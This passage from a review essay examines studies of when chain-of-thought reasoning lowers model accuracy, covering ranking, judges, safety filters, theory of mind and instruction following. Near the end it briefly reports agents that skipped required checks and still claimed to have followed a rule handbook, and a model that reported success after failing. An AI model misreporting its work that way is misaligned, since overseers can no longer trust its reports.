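|---|---|---|
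| Trained without reasoning | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained with reasoning | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained with reasoning, switched off | 58.8 | 30.8 |

The last two rows compare the same weights with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered accuracy even in a model trained to reason, and even on searches designed to require it. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) was an exception on BRIGHT, where it scored 15.6 with reasoning and 11.6 without. The 7B reasoning model also ranked passages better than the directly trained one for math competition problems.

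Reasoning may lower accuracy because it pushes the model's scores toward 0 or 1. The directly trained 7B model scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning model scored almost none in that range and 29.0% above 0.9. When its reasoning was switched off, it scored 21.4% between 0.1 and 0.9.

For example, suppose a model would conclude that passage A is relevant in 90% of its chains and passage B in 60%. If the model scores the passages directly, at 0.9 and 0.6, A always ranks first. If it instead runs one chain per passage and scores each 0 or 1, A ranks higher only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), B ranks higher 6% of the time, and the two tie the other 58%. Averaging over many chains would recover the right order but would take many times the compute.

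Jedidi and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they ignored the order of the passages and checked only whether each one's score fell on the right side of 0.5. The reasoning model made these yes/no decisions better with its reasoning than without it on four of five sets of ordinary web searches, even though it ranked the passages worse. Averaging several chains helped, but the model trained without reasoning still ranked better.

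Models that sort a whole list at once can also waste reasoning by repeatedly revisiting decisions they have already made. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) prints one such chain, which changes the order slightly and then returns to the original order. The study treats the extra text mainly as an inefficiency, because it did not improve the ranking.

### Judges and safety filters

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, say on a scale from 1 to 5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) examines the probability that such a judge assigns to each possible score. Chain of thought tends to concentrate the probability on one score. Judging without it leaves the probability more spread out, which often improved the results, especially when the researchers used the average score instead of the most likely one.

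Suppose a judge gives one answer a 10% chance of scoring 3, a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 30% chance of scoring 5, and gives another answer chances of 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the average scores are 4.2 and 3.8. If the judge reasons first and then gives both answers a 98% chance of scoring 4, both averages are close to 4 and no longer distinguish the answers.

The same problem is more pronounced in safety filters. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested how well models detect toxic or unsafe text with and without thinking. Averaged over nine datasets, QwQ-32B was right 80.6% of the time with thinking and 80.4% without. But a filter on a busy website may be allowed to flag only 1% of harmless messages. With that limit, QwQ-32B caught 8.1% of the harmful messages with thinking and 31.7% without. K2-Think caught 16.1% with thinking and 39.8% without, though its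 overall accuracy was slightly higher with thinking.

Overconfidence could produce this pattern. Suppose a filter is allowed to flag at most ten of every 1,000 harmless messages, but a model that reasons first gives its top score to 50 of them, as well as to most of the harmful messages. Any threshold then flags all 50 or none, so the filter can stay within its limit only by letting nearly everything through.

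A paper that reports only accuracy would not show this loss. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiments are worth repeating on newer ones.

### What other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* includes two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, which gives these CoT effects:

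| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |

Thinking lowered the smaller model's score on HiToM, which is surprising because the questions take several steps to answer. The questions are about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and some go deeper. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* attributes such losses to long reasoning breaking down, since wrong answers tended to be much longer than right ones.

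A simpler explanation may be that answers were cut off before they were finished. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens where they could, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English text. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, above the 55.8% it reached without thinking. The same limit might explain why the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest.

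The losses on ToMATO, which uses conversations between characters, are smaller but harder to dismiss. Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% with its reasoning capped at 1,000 tokens, practically the same as its 73.2% without thinking.

Thinking and direct answering also succeeded on partly different questions. On the most deeply nested HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right both ways, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without it, though some of these differences may be due to chance.

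*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports gains from thinking. On one task, a version of Claude answered 100% of questions correctly with thinking and 92% without it. Thinking also helped on familiar puzzles that the researchers had altered to mislead the models.

### Common sense in 2026 models

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested newer models on 100 questions that people find easy. One question is whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an office across the street. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

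The questions fall into 20 categories, and the effect varied widely among them. On questions about what someone really means in a social situation, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points and Claude's by 33.3. It lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on everyday physics and 13.3 on negations and exceptions, and Claude's by 20.0 on questions that depend on exactly what a phrase covers. Tang suggests that the models' first answers were right and that further reasoning led to wrong ones.

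However, each category has only five questions. The paper reports ten runs but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. Three is almost certainly correct, because the changes are all multiples of one fifteenth. GPT-5.4's loss on physics is then four answers out of 15, which two questions could account for. The prompts also didn't forbid explanations, so the models may have reasoned a little in their replies even with thinking off.

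These results are reasonable evidence that thinking helps current models slightly on common-sense tasks overall, but they are too limited to show on which kinds of these tasks it lowers accuracy.

### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

A model might misread a text at the start and then write reasoning that supports the misreading. Cox and colleagues tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They applied it at the last token before the reasoning began and tried to predict the final answer.

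A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a question the model will answer "yes" above one it will answer "no", so guessing would give 0.5. The probes scored between 0.988 and 1.000 on anachronisms and at least 0.993 on social behaviour. On logical deduction, where the reasoning contributed more to the answer, they scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

Other tests supported this finding. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. They also pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer during the reasoning. In one example, the model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify its new answer. The intervention is artificial, but it shows that a model can make up facts to support an answer it was already likely to give.

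Justifying an answer the model would have given anyway can't by itself explain a loss in accuracy, because the answer is the same as without chain of thought. For accuracy to fall, something must also change the answer.

In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which lost 10 points on anachronisms, the probe predicted the final answers almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. The request to reason may therefore have immediately changed which answer the model favored, much as Peng and colleagues found that it changed which parts of a picture a model attends to. Alternatively, the reasoning may have moved the threshold between "yes" and "no". The probe's score wouldn't show this shift because it depends only on how the probe orders the questions.

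Mistakes in the written reasoning can also lead a model to change an answer that was initially correct. When Cox and colleagues inserted a chain of thought containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its correct answers on anachronisms, including models that didn't need the reasoning to answer correctly.

### Signals that are easy to put into words

A chain of thought mentions only some of the signals in a text. If the model then relies on what it has written, it gives too much weight to the signals that are easy to name.

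A review might contain ten faint signs of enthusiasm, each worth +0.2, and one obvious flaw worth −1, for a positive total of +1. A chain of thought that mentions the flaw and only three of the faint signs would total −0.4 and lead to a negative classification, even though every statement in it could be true.

*Task Complexity Matters* describes failures much like this. When classifying clearly positive film reviews, thinking models often pointed out small faults, such as a weak subplot, and this occasionally reversed the verdict. The researchers don't say how often. Thinking barely changed the average score on film reviews, so these reversals must be rare or offset by corrections elsewhere.

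Hate speech is sometimes only implied, as in "He's one of those people". The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that spelling out the implication helps models detect it.

### A different standard

Reasoning can also change the standard a model applies. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.4 and several Qwen3 models, to estimate what share of non-binary people would call a comment toxic. In their reasoning, the models tended to decide for themselves whether the comment was toxic. One reasoned that few non-binary people would object because the comment didn't target them directly.

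This pushed the estimates down. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's estimates averaged 79%, while the true average was 63%, so lowering them made the model more accurate. The same shift would make a model less accurate if its estimates were already too low. The researchers describe their reading of the chains as preliminary, but this kind of shift would explain why reasoning helped some small models so much on sarcasm and hurt another.

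*To Jev or Not?* (2026) studies hate-speech moderation in which a model breaks the decision into parts. Doing so makes the model more or less likely to label a text as hate speech, and this shift alone might explain an improvement. As a control, the researchers keep the direct classifier and adjust only its threshold, using 200 labelled texts. If that works equally well, the extra steps did not improve the model's judgement. The same control would show whether chain of thought changes how well a model judges text or only shifts its threshold.

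### Are the labels quick judgements themselves?

The "correct" label for a text is often the one most annotators chose, and they may have worked fast. A model that answers at once might then match their labels better than one that deliberates, even if the deliberation is sound. The same doubt about whose ratings were right applies to the strawberry jam experiment.

The results on financial sentiment are open to this objection, because they measure agreement with human labels. *Reasoning or Overthinking* interprets the advantage of direct answering as a closer match to quick, intuitive human judgement.

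Hasty labelling can't explain every loss. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 10 points on detecting anachronisms, even though whether a statement contains one is a matter of fact. In the sarcasm dataset used by Guo and colleagues, the people who wrote the tweets also labelled them, so the right answer is what the writer meant, not how a stranger read it. If hasty labels explained why direct answers did better, Llama 3.1 8B should have lost less on sarcasm than on irony, but it lost twice as much.

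Some texts have no single correct label. If three of five annotators call a post hateful, the useful answer may be "60%". *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict that share for hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. It compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series to ordinary models used with and without chain of thought.

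On posts the annotators disagreed on, the average gap between the predicted and true share without examples in the prompt was 0.26 for ordinary models answering directly, 0.21 for the same models with chain of thought and 0.25 for reasoning models. With examples, the gaps were 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26. Chain of thought therefore helped ordinary models when the prompt had no examples and made no difference when it did. The reasoning models did worse than ordinary models with chain of thought, but this may be due to their training, since they have different weights.

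Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's R1 and V3 disagreed. In 85% of them, R1, the reasoning model, focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them alike, while V3 took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. Training on mathematics and code rewards a single right answer, which may lead a model to treat every task as having one.

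Researchers could collect two sets of labels for the same texts, one from people who answer within a few seconds and one from people who have time to reconsider. This would test whether the apparent loss in accuracy comes from the labels or from the models' reasoning. If direct answers matched the quick labels better and reasoned answers matched the careful ones better, much of the loss would come from the labels. If direct answers matched both sets better, the loss would come from the reasoning.

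## Following exact instructions

A user may ask for an answer in fewer than 100 words, entirely in lower case or without any commas. Rules like these are easy to understand, but a single mistake breaks them. The user has already put them into words, so difficulty in stating them can't explain a model's failures.

Models from 2024 and early 2025 usually broke more of these rules when a prompt asked them to reason first. Later tests that switched thinking on and off in the same model found small changes in overall compliance, some up and some down. Thinking made the models better at following some rules that involve counting or organising the whole answer, and worse at following rules that one wrong character can break.

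### Two tests of obedience

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the main early study and uses two tests. One of them, IFEval, contains 541 prompts with a total of 834 constraints of 25 types. Each prompt has one to three constraints, all of which a program can check. For example, one prompt asks for a haiku in Italian about a yacht, with at least four n's and no commas. The program checks only the language, the letters and the commas.

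Researchers score IFEval either by constraint or by prompt. If the haiku has enough n's and is in Italian but contains a comma, it gets two out of three when scored by constraint and zero when scored by prompt. Li and colleagues scored by constraint and ignored small deviations, such as formatting marks around an answer.

ComplexBench has 1,150 longer instructions that combine constraints in four ways:

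- **And:** the answer must satisfy several constraints at once, such as a humorous tone and a limit of 50 words.
- **Chain:** the model must do things in order, such as summarising a text and then translating the summary.
- **Selection:** the right action depends on a condition, such as listing the drugs if a text is about medicine and otherwise giving it a title.
- **Nested:** one of these structures contains another.

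If a model fails a step, it automatically fails every constraint that depends on that step. Programs check some of the constraints and a language model judges the rest.

### Losses from a reasoning prompt

The reasoning prompt told models to think step by step about "the constraints and conditions in the instruction" before answering. These are some of the results:

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, chain of thought | CoT effect on IFEval | CoT effect on ComplexBench |
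|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | −16.2 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | −8.3 | −6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | −8.3 | −10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | −7.4 | −4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | −7.0 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | +3.4 | −2.1 |

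Of the 13 models with published IFEval scores, 12 did worse with chain of thought, and the average change was −5.6 points. Mixtral was the exception, but it and every other model lost accuracy on ComplexBench. The models lost accuracy even though the prompt included a reminder to consider the constraints.

Llama 3 8B lost 16 points on IFEval, by far the largest drop of any model, but almost nothing on ComplexBench. If reasoning had made it worse at following instructions in general, both scores should have fallen. IFEval's particular constraints, or how the researchers scored them, probably explain much of the loss.

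One published example raises a doubt about the scoring. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before writing the Italian haiku, the poem met all three constraints, but Li and colleagues marked it as breaking the ban on commas because the reasoning contained them. They say elsewhere that they scored only the answers. If the scoring program also read the reasoning in other cases, some of the loss on IFEval does not reflect worse answers.

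Built-in reasoning made less difference. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking lowered its score from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval, a difference of about three constraints out of 834, and from 69.8% to 69.0% on ComplexBench. DeepSeek-R1, which has different weights from DeepSeek-V3, scored 83.3% on IFEval, compared with 85.2% for V3. The two were almost equal on ComplexBench, at 71.1% and 71.2%.

### What went right and wrong in the answers

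Li and colleagues read the answers to all 541 IFEval prompts and to more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning tended to help with structure, such as producing valid JSON (a standard data format) or putting the whole answer in quotation marks, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. In one case, a cover letter had to end with an exact phrase and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered directly. With reasoning, it wrote that nothing could follow the phrase and left the full stop out.

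Reasoning lowered accuracy when models planned the content and neglected simple rules, for example by exceeding a word limit or using capitals in a lower-case answer. It also led them to add material meant to be helpful, such as an English translation of a text that was supposed to be only in another language.

The published example of a neglected rule may not show neglect. A user asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repeat the request and then write an advertisement for a hotel-booking product, with no commas. With reasoning, the model wrote the advertisement without commas, but it copied one more sentence of the request than it did when answering directly, and that sentence contained a comma. Li and colleagues suggest that planning the advertisement distracted the model, but it may instead have copied the request too thoroughly.

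The lists of gains and losses also overlap. Leaving out a final full stop is listed as a gain from reasoning and adding text after a required closing phrase as a loss, though both rules concern how a response ends. The examples show how reasoning can affect compliance, but not which rules it helps with on balance.

### Attention to the constraints

Li and colleagues also tested whether models pay less attention to the constraints after reasoning. They had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that state a constraint. Let C be the set of those tokens, and let aⱼ be the share of the model's attention that token j receives as the model writes its next token, averaged over the parallel attention units in a layer. Then

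constraint attention = (sum of aⱼ over all j in C) / |C|.

The researchers averaged the models' attention to the constraints over the tokens of the answer, with and without reasoning. Attention was usually lower with reasoning, and the drop was larger on average in cases where reasoning led the model to break constraints than in cases where it helped. The published measurements come from two small models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

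Attention to the constraints would fall even if reasoning didn't change how the model weights them relative to other tokens, because attention shares always add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over them, so each receives 1%. If the model then writes 300 tokens of reasoning and still spreads its attention evenly, each token receives 0.25%, so attention to the constraints has fallen by three quarters.

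The measure also counts only attention to the constraint's original wording in the prompt. A model that writes "I should avoid using any commas" in its reasoning may attend to that reminder instead, and the measure would record this as neglect of the constraint.

Neither point fully explains why the drop in attention was larger when reasoning lowered the score. Longer reasoning would dilute attention more, but the length of the reasoning was almost unrelated to its effect on the score, with correlations between −0.18 and +0.15. This is also evidence that contextual distance wasn't the main reason models broke constraints. Some constraints may be hard for a model to process, which could cause both low attention and mistakes. The correlation between the two therefore doesn't show that low attention caused the mistakes.

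In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and added constraints that its correct answer had met, such as a certain length or method. The constraints should have made no difference, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved only 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. On mathematics problems, models paid more attention to the constraints in failed runs than in successful ones, after correcting for the constraints' share of the text.

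The two findings are compatible because failure here meant a wrong answer, not a broken constraint. But more attention to the constraints evidently isn't always better.

To show that attention is a cause, researchers would have to change it and measure the effect. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes ways to do this, including one that adds a fixed amount to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens. Researchers could apply this method while a model writes its answer, both with and without reasoning. If it prevented many more constraint violations with reasoning than without, low attention to the instruction would probably be one reason that reasoning causes violations.

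### Four attempts to repair the loss

Li and colleagues tried four remedies. In one, they put a few corrected examples of reasoning and answers in the prompt. In another, called self-reflection, the model checked its answer against the constraints and revised it if necessary. The other two choose when to reason: either the model decides from the instruction alone, or a separately trained classifier decides for it. These are some of the results on IFEval, in per cent:

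| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Examples | Self-reflection | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
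| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

The examples helped some models and badly hurt the Llama models. Li and colleagues note that they had room for only four examples and took them from the outputs of particular models. These limits might explain a small benefit, but they hardly explain a loss of 33 points.

When models decided for themselves whether to reason, they tended to do it too often. The two larger Llama models in the table scored exactly the same as they had with chain of thought, so they probably reasoned almost every time. Letting the model decide worked better on ComplexBench, where every model scored higher than it did when it always reasoned.

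Li and colleagues recommend the classifier as the best remedy overall because it improved on chain of thought for nearly every model on both tests. On IFEval, however, the classifier scored below direct answering for 10 of the 13 models. On ComplexBench, it often came within a point of direct answering, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was a point better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from skipping the reasoning, which doesn't require training a classifier for each model.

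The classifiers' typical accuracy of 75% to 92% is also less impressive than it sounds. If reasoning improves the answer on only 10% of prompts, a classifier that always predicts no improvement is right 90% of the time.

Self-reflection beat direct answering on IFEval for 7 of the 13 models, with a margin of almost 11 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. It failed with weak models and usually lowered scores on ComplexBench. It also lets a model revise its answer, which the experiment didn't allow for direct answers, so some or all of the advantage may come from checking the answer rather than from reasoning before writing it.

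### The same models with thinking on and off

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran a better controlled test on IFEval, switching thinking on and off in five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. The prompts were identical in both modes, and the scoring program saw only the final answers. These scores count a prompt as correct only if the answer meets every constraint:

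| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | CoT effect | Prompts gained | Prompts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06% | 49.72% | +1.66 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
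| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37% | 64.70% | +3.33 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40% | 63.40% | 0.00 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98% | 72.46% | +1.48 | 10.4% | 8.5% |

All five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with thinking on, while three Hunyuan models did slightly better and one stayed level.

Even the largest change could be due to the choice of prompts. Qwen3-1.7B lost 11.8% of the 541 prompts, or about 64, and gained 8.3%, or about 45. The net loss is 19 prompts. By the paired-count method, its standard error is

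√(64 + 45 − 19²/541) / 541 ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

The loss of 3.5 points is about 1.8 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from −7.3 to +0.3. By the same calculation, none of the nine models' scores changed by as much as two standard errors.

All five Qwen3 models lost accuracy, which makes a real loss more likely, but they aren't five independent tests because they answered the same prompts and had similar training. Repeating the Qwen3 runs with other random seeds changed the effects by at most 0.55 points. This is only weak evidence that the effects are reliable, because the models always chose their most likely next token, so changing the seed could make little difference.

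Thinking switched between 10% and 24% of prompts from pass to fail or the reverse, depending on the model, which is far more than one would infer from the totals.

### Planning and precision

Senthil Kumar then found that thinking tended to help Qwen3 with five types of constraints, called planning constraints, such as writing a set number of words, using a letter a certain number of times, and starting a particular paragraph with a given word. Thinking consistently hurt performance on nine types, called precision constraints, such as avoiding commas, writing everything in lower case, copying the prompt exactly, and ending with a set phrase. The other 11 types showed no clear pattern.

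Across the Qwen3 models combined, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on planning constraints and lowered it by 8.5 points on precision constraints. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the figures can't confirm the grouping. A group made up of constraint types that got worse is certain to get worse overall.

The Hunyuan results are a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. In all four models, thinking raised scores on planning constraints by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered them on precision constraints by 5.3 to 9.6 points. Even the models whose total score rose got worse at following exact local rules. This is good evidence that the split isn't specific to Qwen3, although both model families answered the same 541 prompts.

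The pattern is better supported than the names of the groups. "Planning" plausibly describes what the five improved types have in common, but a reader couldn't have used it to pick out exactly those five in advance. Writing a set number of paragraphs, sentences or bullet points also takes planning, yet thinking had no consistent effect on those constraints in Qwen3.

In one example that Li and colleagues chose, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet end a letter exactly as required, but the split shows that reasoning made Qwen3 worse on balance at following that type of constraint.

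### Longer answers, more chances to slip

A longer answer has more chances to break a rule. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a comma, a 10-sentence answer meets a no-comma rule about 90% of the time, and a 20-sentence answer about 82%. Every Qwen3 model wrote longer final answers on average with thinking on, by 11 to 67 words. The length of the typical answer hardly changed except in the smallest model, so a few very long answers account for much of the increase.

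Senthil Kumar therefore compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths. The loss on precision constraints shrank from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3, depending on how closely the lengths had to match. The gain on planning constraints hardly changed.

This doesn't prove that length caused most of the loss. When a model adds an English explanation to a text meant to be only in Hindi, the addition both lengthens the answer and breaks the rule. Matching on length removes such cases, even though the experiment should count the unwanted explanation as harm. The closest matching also kept only 24% of the pairs.

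The models usually didn't forget the rules while reasoning, and could evidently write about a rule and then break it. Senthil Kumar used a program trained for search engines to score how relevant the reasoning was to each constraint. For planning constraints, average relevance was highest in the 39 cases where the model broke the rule with thinking on but obeyed it with thinking off. For precision constraints, this score barely predicted success, though a cruder measure of relevance was positively linked to it.

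Some of the damage may also occur before the model writes any reasoning. Senthil Kumar recorded the internal activity of a successful run as the model read the prompt, then copied parts of it into the failing run. At least one such change repaired 52% of the precision constraints that thinking had broken, compared with 31% of the planning constraints that the model met only with thinking on. This fits the idea that planning gains depend on the written reasoning, while some precision losses come simply from switching into thinking mode. The test covers only constraints that switched between pass and fail, and many of these may have been borderline anyway.

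### Other models and other kinds of instruction

Results from other tests are mixed. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that longer chains and training for reasoning often made models worse at following constraints while solving mathematics problems. *CIFE* (2025), which tests 14 models on constraints for code, found the reverse. Granite 3.3 8B followed the constraints better with reasoning than without it, and OpenAI's o3-mini did better than GPT-4o. Writing code that meets many requirements at once may be more like planning than like following a rule such as avoiding commas.

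*The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted violations of detailed instructions. GPT-5 had the fewest, at 660, compared with 812 for o4-mini and 1,061 for DeepSeek R1. The paper says GPT-5 achieved this without extra computation, but the model was run on the "medium" setting, which is normally a level of reasoning effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved modestly with thinking on. These results suggest that a model from 2025 can reason and still follow instructions well, though only the Gemini comparison directly tests whether reasoning helped.

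*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models follow instructions about the language, format or length of their reasoning, and found that fewer than 25% of the reasoning chains complied. A model that ignores these instructions may still follow every rule in its final answer.

### Skipping a required tool call

An agent is a model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Its instructions may require a particular call, such as checking the stock before ordering more. In *MANTRA* (2026), omitting a required call accounts for 58% of agents' failures, although the test doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

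*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a Qwen3-8B agent's reasoning led it to skip a tool call it needed. In one, the agent did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, while the same agent with thinking turned off ran code and got it right. In another, it decided that an online document was inaccessible without trying to find it.

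Gains outweighed such cases. When the model that directed the work used thinking, the score on GAIA, a test of tool use, rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. On competition mathematics, the agent stopped calling tools and its score rose from 20% to 55%. Fewer tool calls are therefore a sign of failure only if the task or the instructions require those calls.

Thinking can also make a model choose the wrong tool. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that turning thinking on lowered the F1 score for selecting tools from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. In *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026), Qwen 2.5 1.5B chose and filled in the right function 44% of the time when answering directly, 64% after 32 tokens of reasoning and 25% after 256. With the longer reasoning, it sometimes named functions that didn't exist, such as one about photosynthesis when asked about the weather.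 This is a small model from 2024 that never stopped reasoning before the limit, so it may have kept going after finishing the task.

In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), by contrast, access to extra tools made a reasoning model better at operating a computer and its non-reasoning counterpart worse. The non-reasoning model used fewer of the tools and more often reported success when it had failed.

More reasoning doesn't reliably fix skipped checks either. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents follow a long handbook of standing rules. Some agents skipped a required check and carried on as if it had passed, and nearly every failed run ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook. The failures persisted even at maximum reasoning effort, and sometimes got worse. The paper recommends enforcing such rules with software outside the model, which can block an action until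 the agent has done the required check.

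## Whether human failures predict model failures

People use language models for far more tasks than anyone could test with and without reasoning, so Liu and colleagues looked for a shortcut. They took six kinds of task on which psychologists had reported that verbal thinking or deliberation makes people do worse, and asked which of these failures would also occur in models.

"Mind Your Step (by Step)" predicted that chain-of-thought would lower accuracy at learning artificial grammars, recognizing faces and classifying vehicles when some are exceptions to the rule, and most of the 2024 models tested did lose accuracy. It predicted that a loss need not occur on a logic task, a task about tilting glasses and a choice between apartments, and the results were mixed. The parallel with people has helped find tasks worth testing, but the evidence that models fail for the same reasons as people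 is weak.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thinking in words makes people worse at the task.
2. The harm comes from a limit of language or of generalisation, such as a lack of words for fine detail or a preference for broad rules. It doesn't come from human memory, training or bodily experience.
3. Models that reason in words share that limit.
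4. Chain of thought should therefore make models worse at the task.

The evidence that thinking makes people do worse is strong for recognizing faces, mixed for learning artificial grammars and poor for choosing apartments, where a large replication found no reliable benefit from distraction over deliberation. If deliberation doesn't harm people's choices, the apartment task provides no human failure from which to predict a model's.

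Even where the harm is real, psychologists disagree about its cause. In their paper, Liu and colleagues attribute the face effect to the inadequacy of language, but on their conference poster they give a reason close to the processing account, that people describe a face one feature at a time. A lack of words would affect anyone who relies on a description, whereas a habit of looking at single features may be peculiar to human vision.

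The third premise is the most doubtful. In its favour, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites several tasks on which models that reason in images, or in internal states without words, beat models that reason in text. But *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that reasoning lowered accuracy less when models saw the image again at intervals, or when a prompt told them to look at it. Neither change altered the models' vocabulary, so part of the loss came from neglecting the image.

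If reasoning fails on these tasks because models lack skill, rather than because of a limit of language, the failures should fade as models improve. On the hidden-automaton task, which is related to artificial grammars, GPT-5 reasoned almost perfectly once the prompt told it what kind of rule to look for. This suggests that a lack of skill causes the failures.

The conclusion also needs more than the three premises. Chain-of-thought reasoning can lower a model's accuracy only if the model does reasonably well without it, as Liu and colleagues recognise, and only if the reasoning changes the model's answer.

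### Explaining a contradiction

The statement "If the kettle is boiling, then it is always the case that the water is hot" contradicts "The kettle is boiling, but it is not the case that the water is hot." It doesn't contradict "It is not the case that the water is hot", because the kettle may be off. In symbols, A → B is incompatible with A ∧ ¬B but compatible with ¬B.

In a 2012 experiment, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that people became worse at recognising that two statements contradicted each other after explaining how both could be true. They used 12 pairs of statements. Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,608 pairs, mostly from two standard datasets, MNLI and SNLI. They made one contradictory and one consistent question from each pair, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

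One reasoning prompt asked the model to reason before answering. The other followed the human experiment and asked it to explain first why the second statement could be true. The two gave very similar results, so the researchers averaged them:

| Model | MNLI, direct | MNLI, chain of thought | CoT effect on MNLI | CoT effect on SNLI | CoT effect on synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2% | 93.9% | +40.7 | +42.9 | +23.0 |
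| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 81.6% | +26.0 | +31.9 | +15.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 67.5% | +2.3 | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.7% | 58.8% | −3.9 | −7.5 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2% | 68.2% | −5.0 | −4.9 | +1.0 |

The losses on MNLI and SNLI are roughly two to four standard errors, so they are probably real.

The paper's explanation is that most models were close to chance without reasoning and had little accuracy to lose. This fits GPT-4o and Llama, but it doesn't explain why reasoning didn't improve Gemini's accuracy. Gemini's direct answers left 27 points of room for improvement, and GPT-4o's result shows that a model can solve almost all of these problems with written reasoning, so Gemini probably reasoned less well than GPT-4o.

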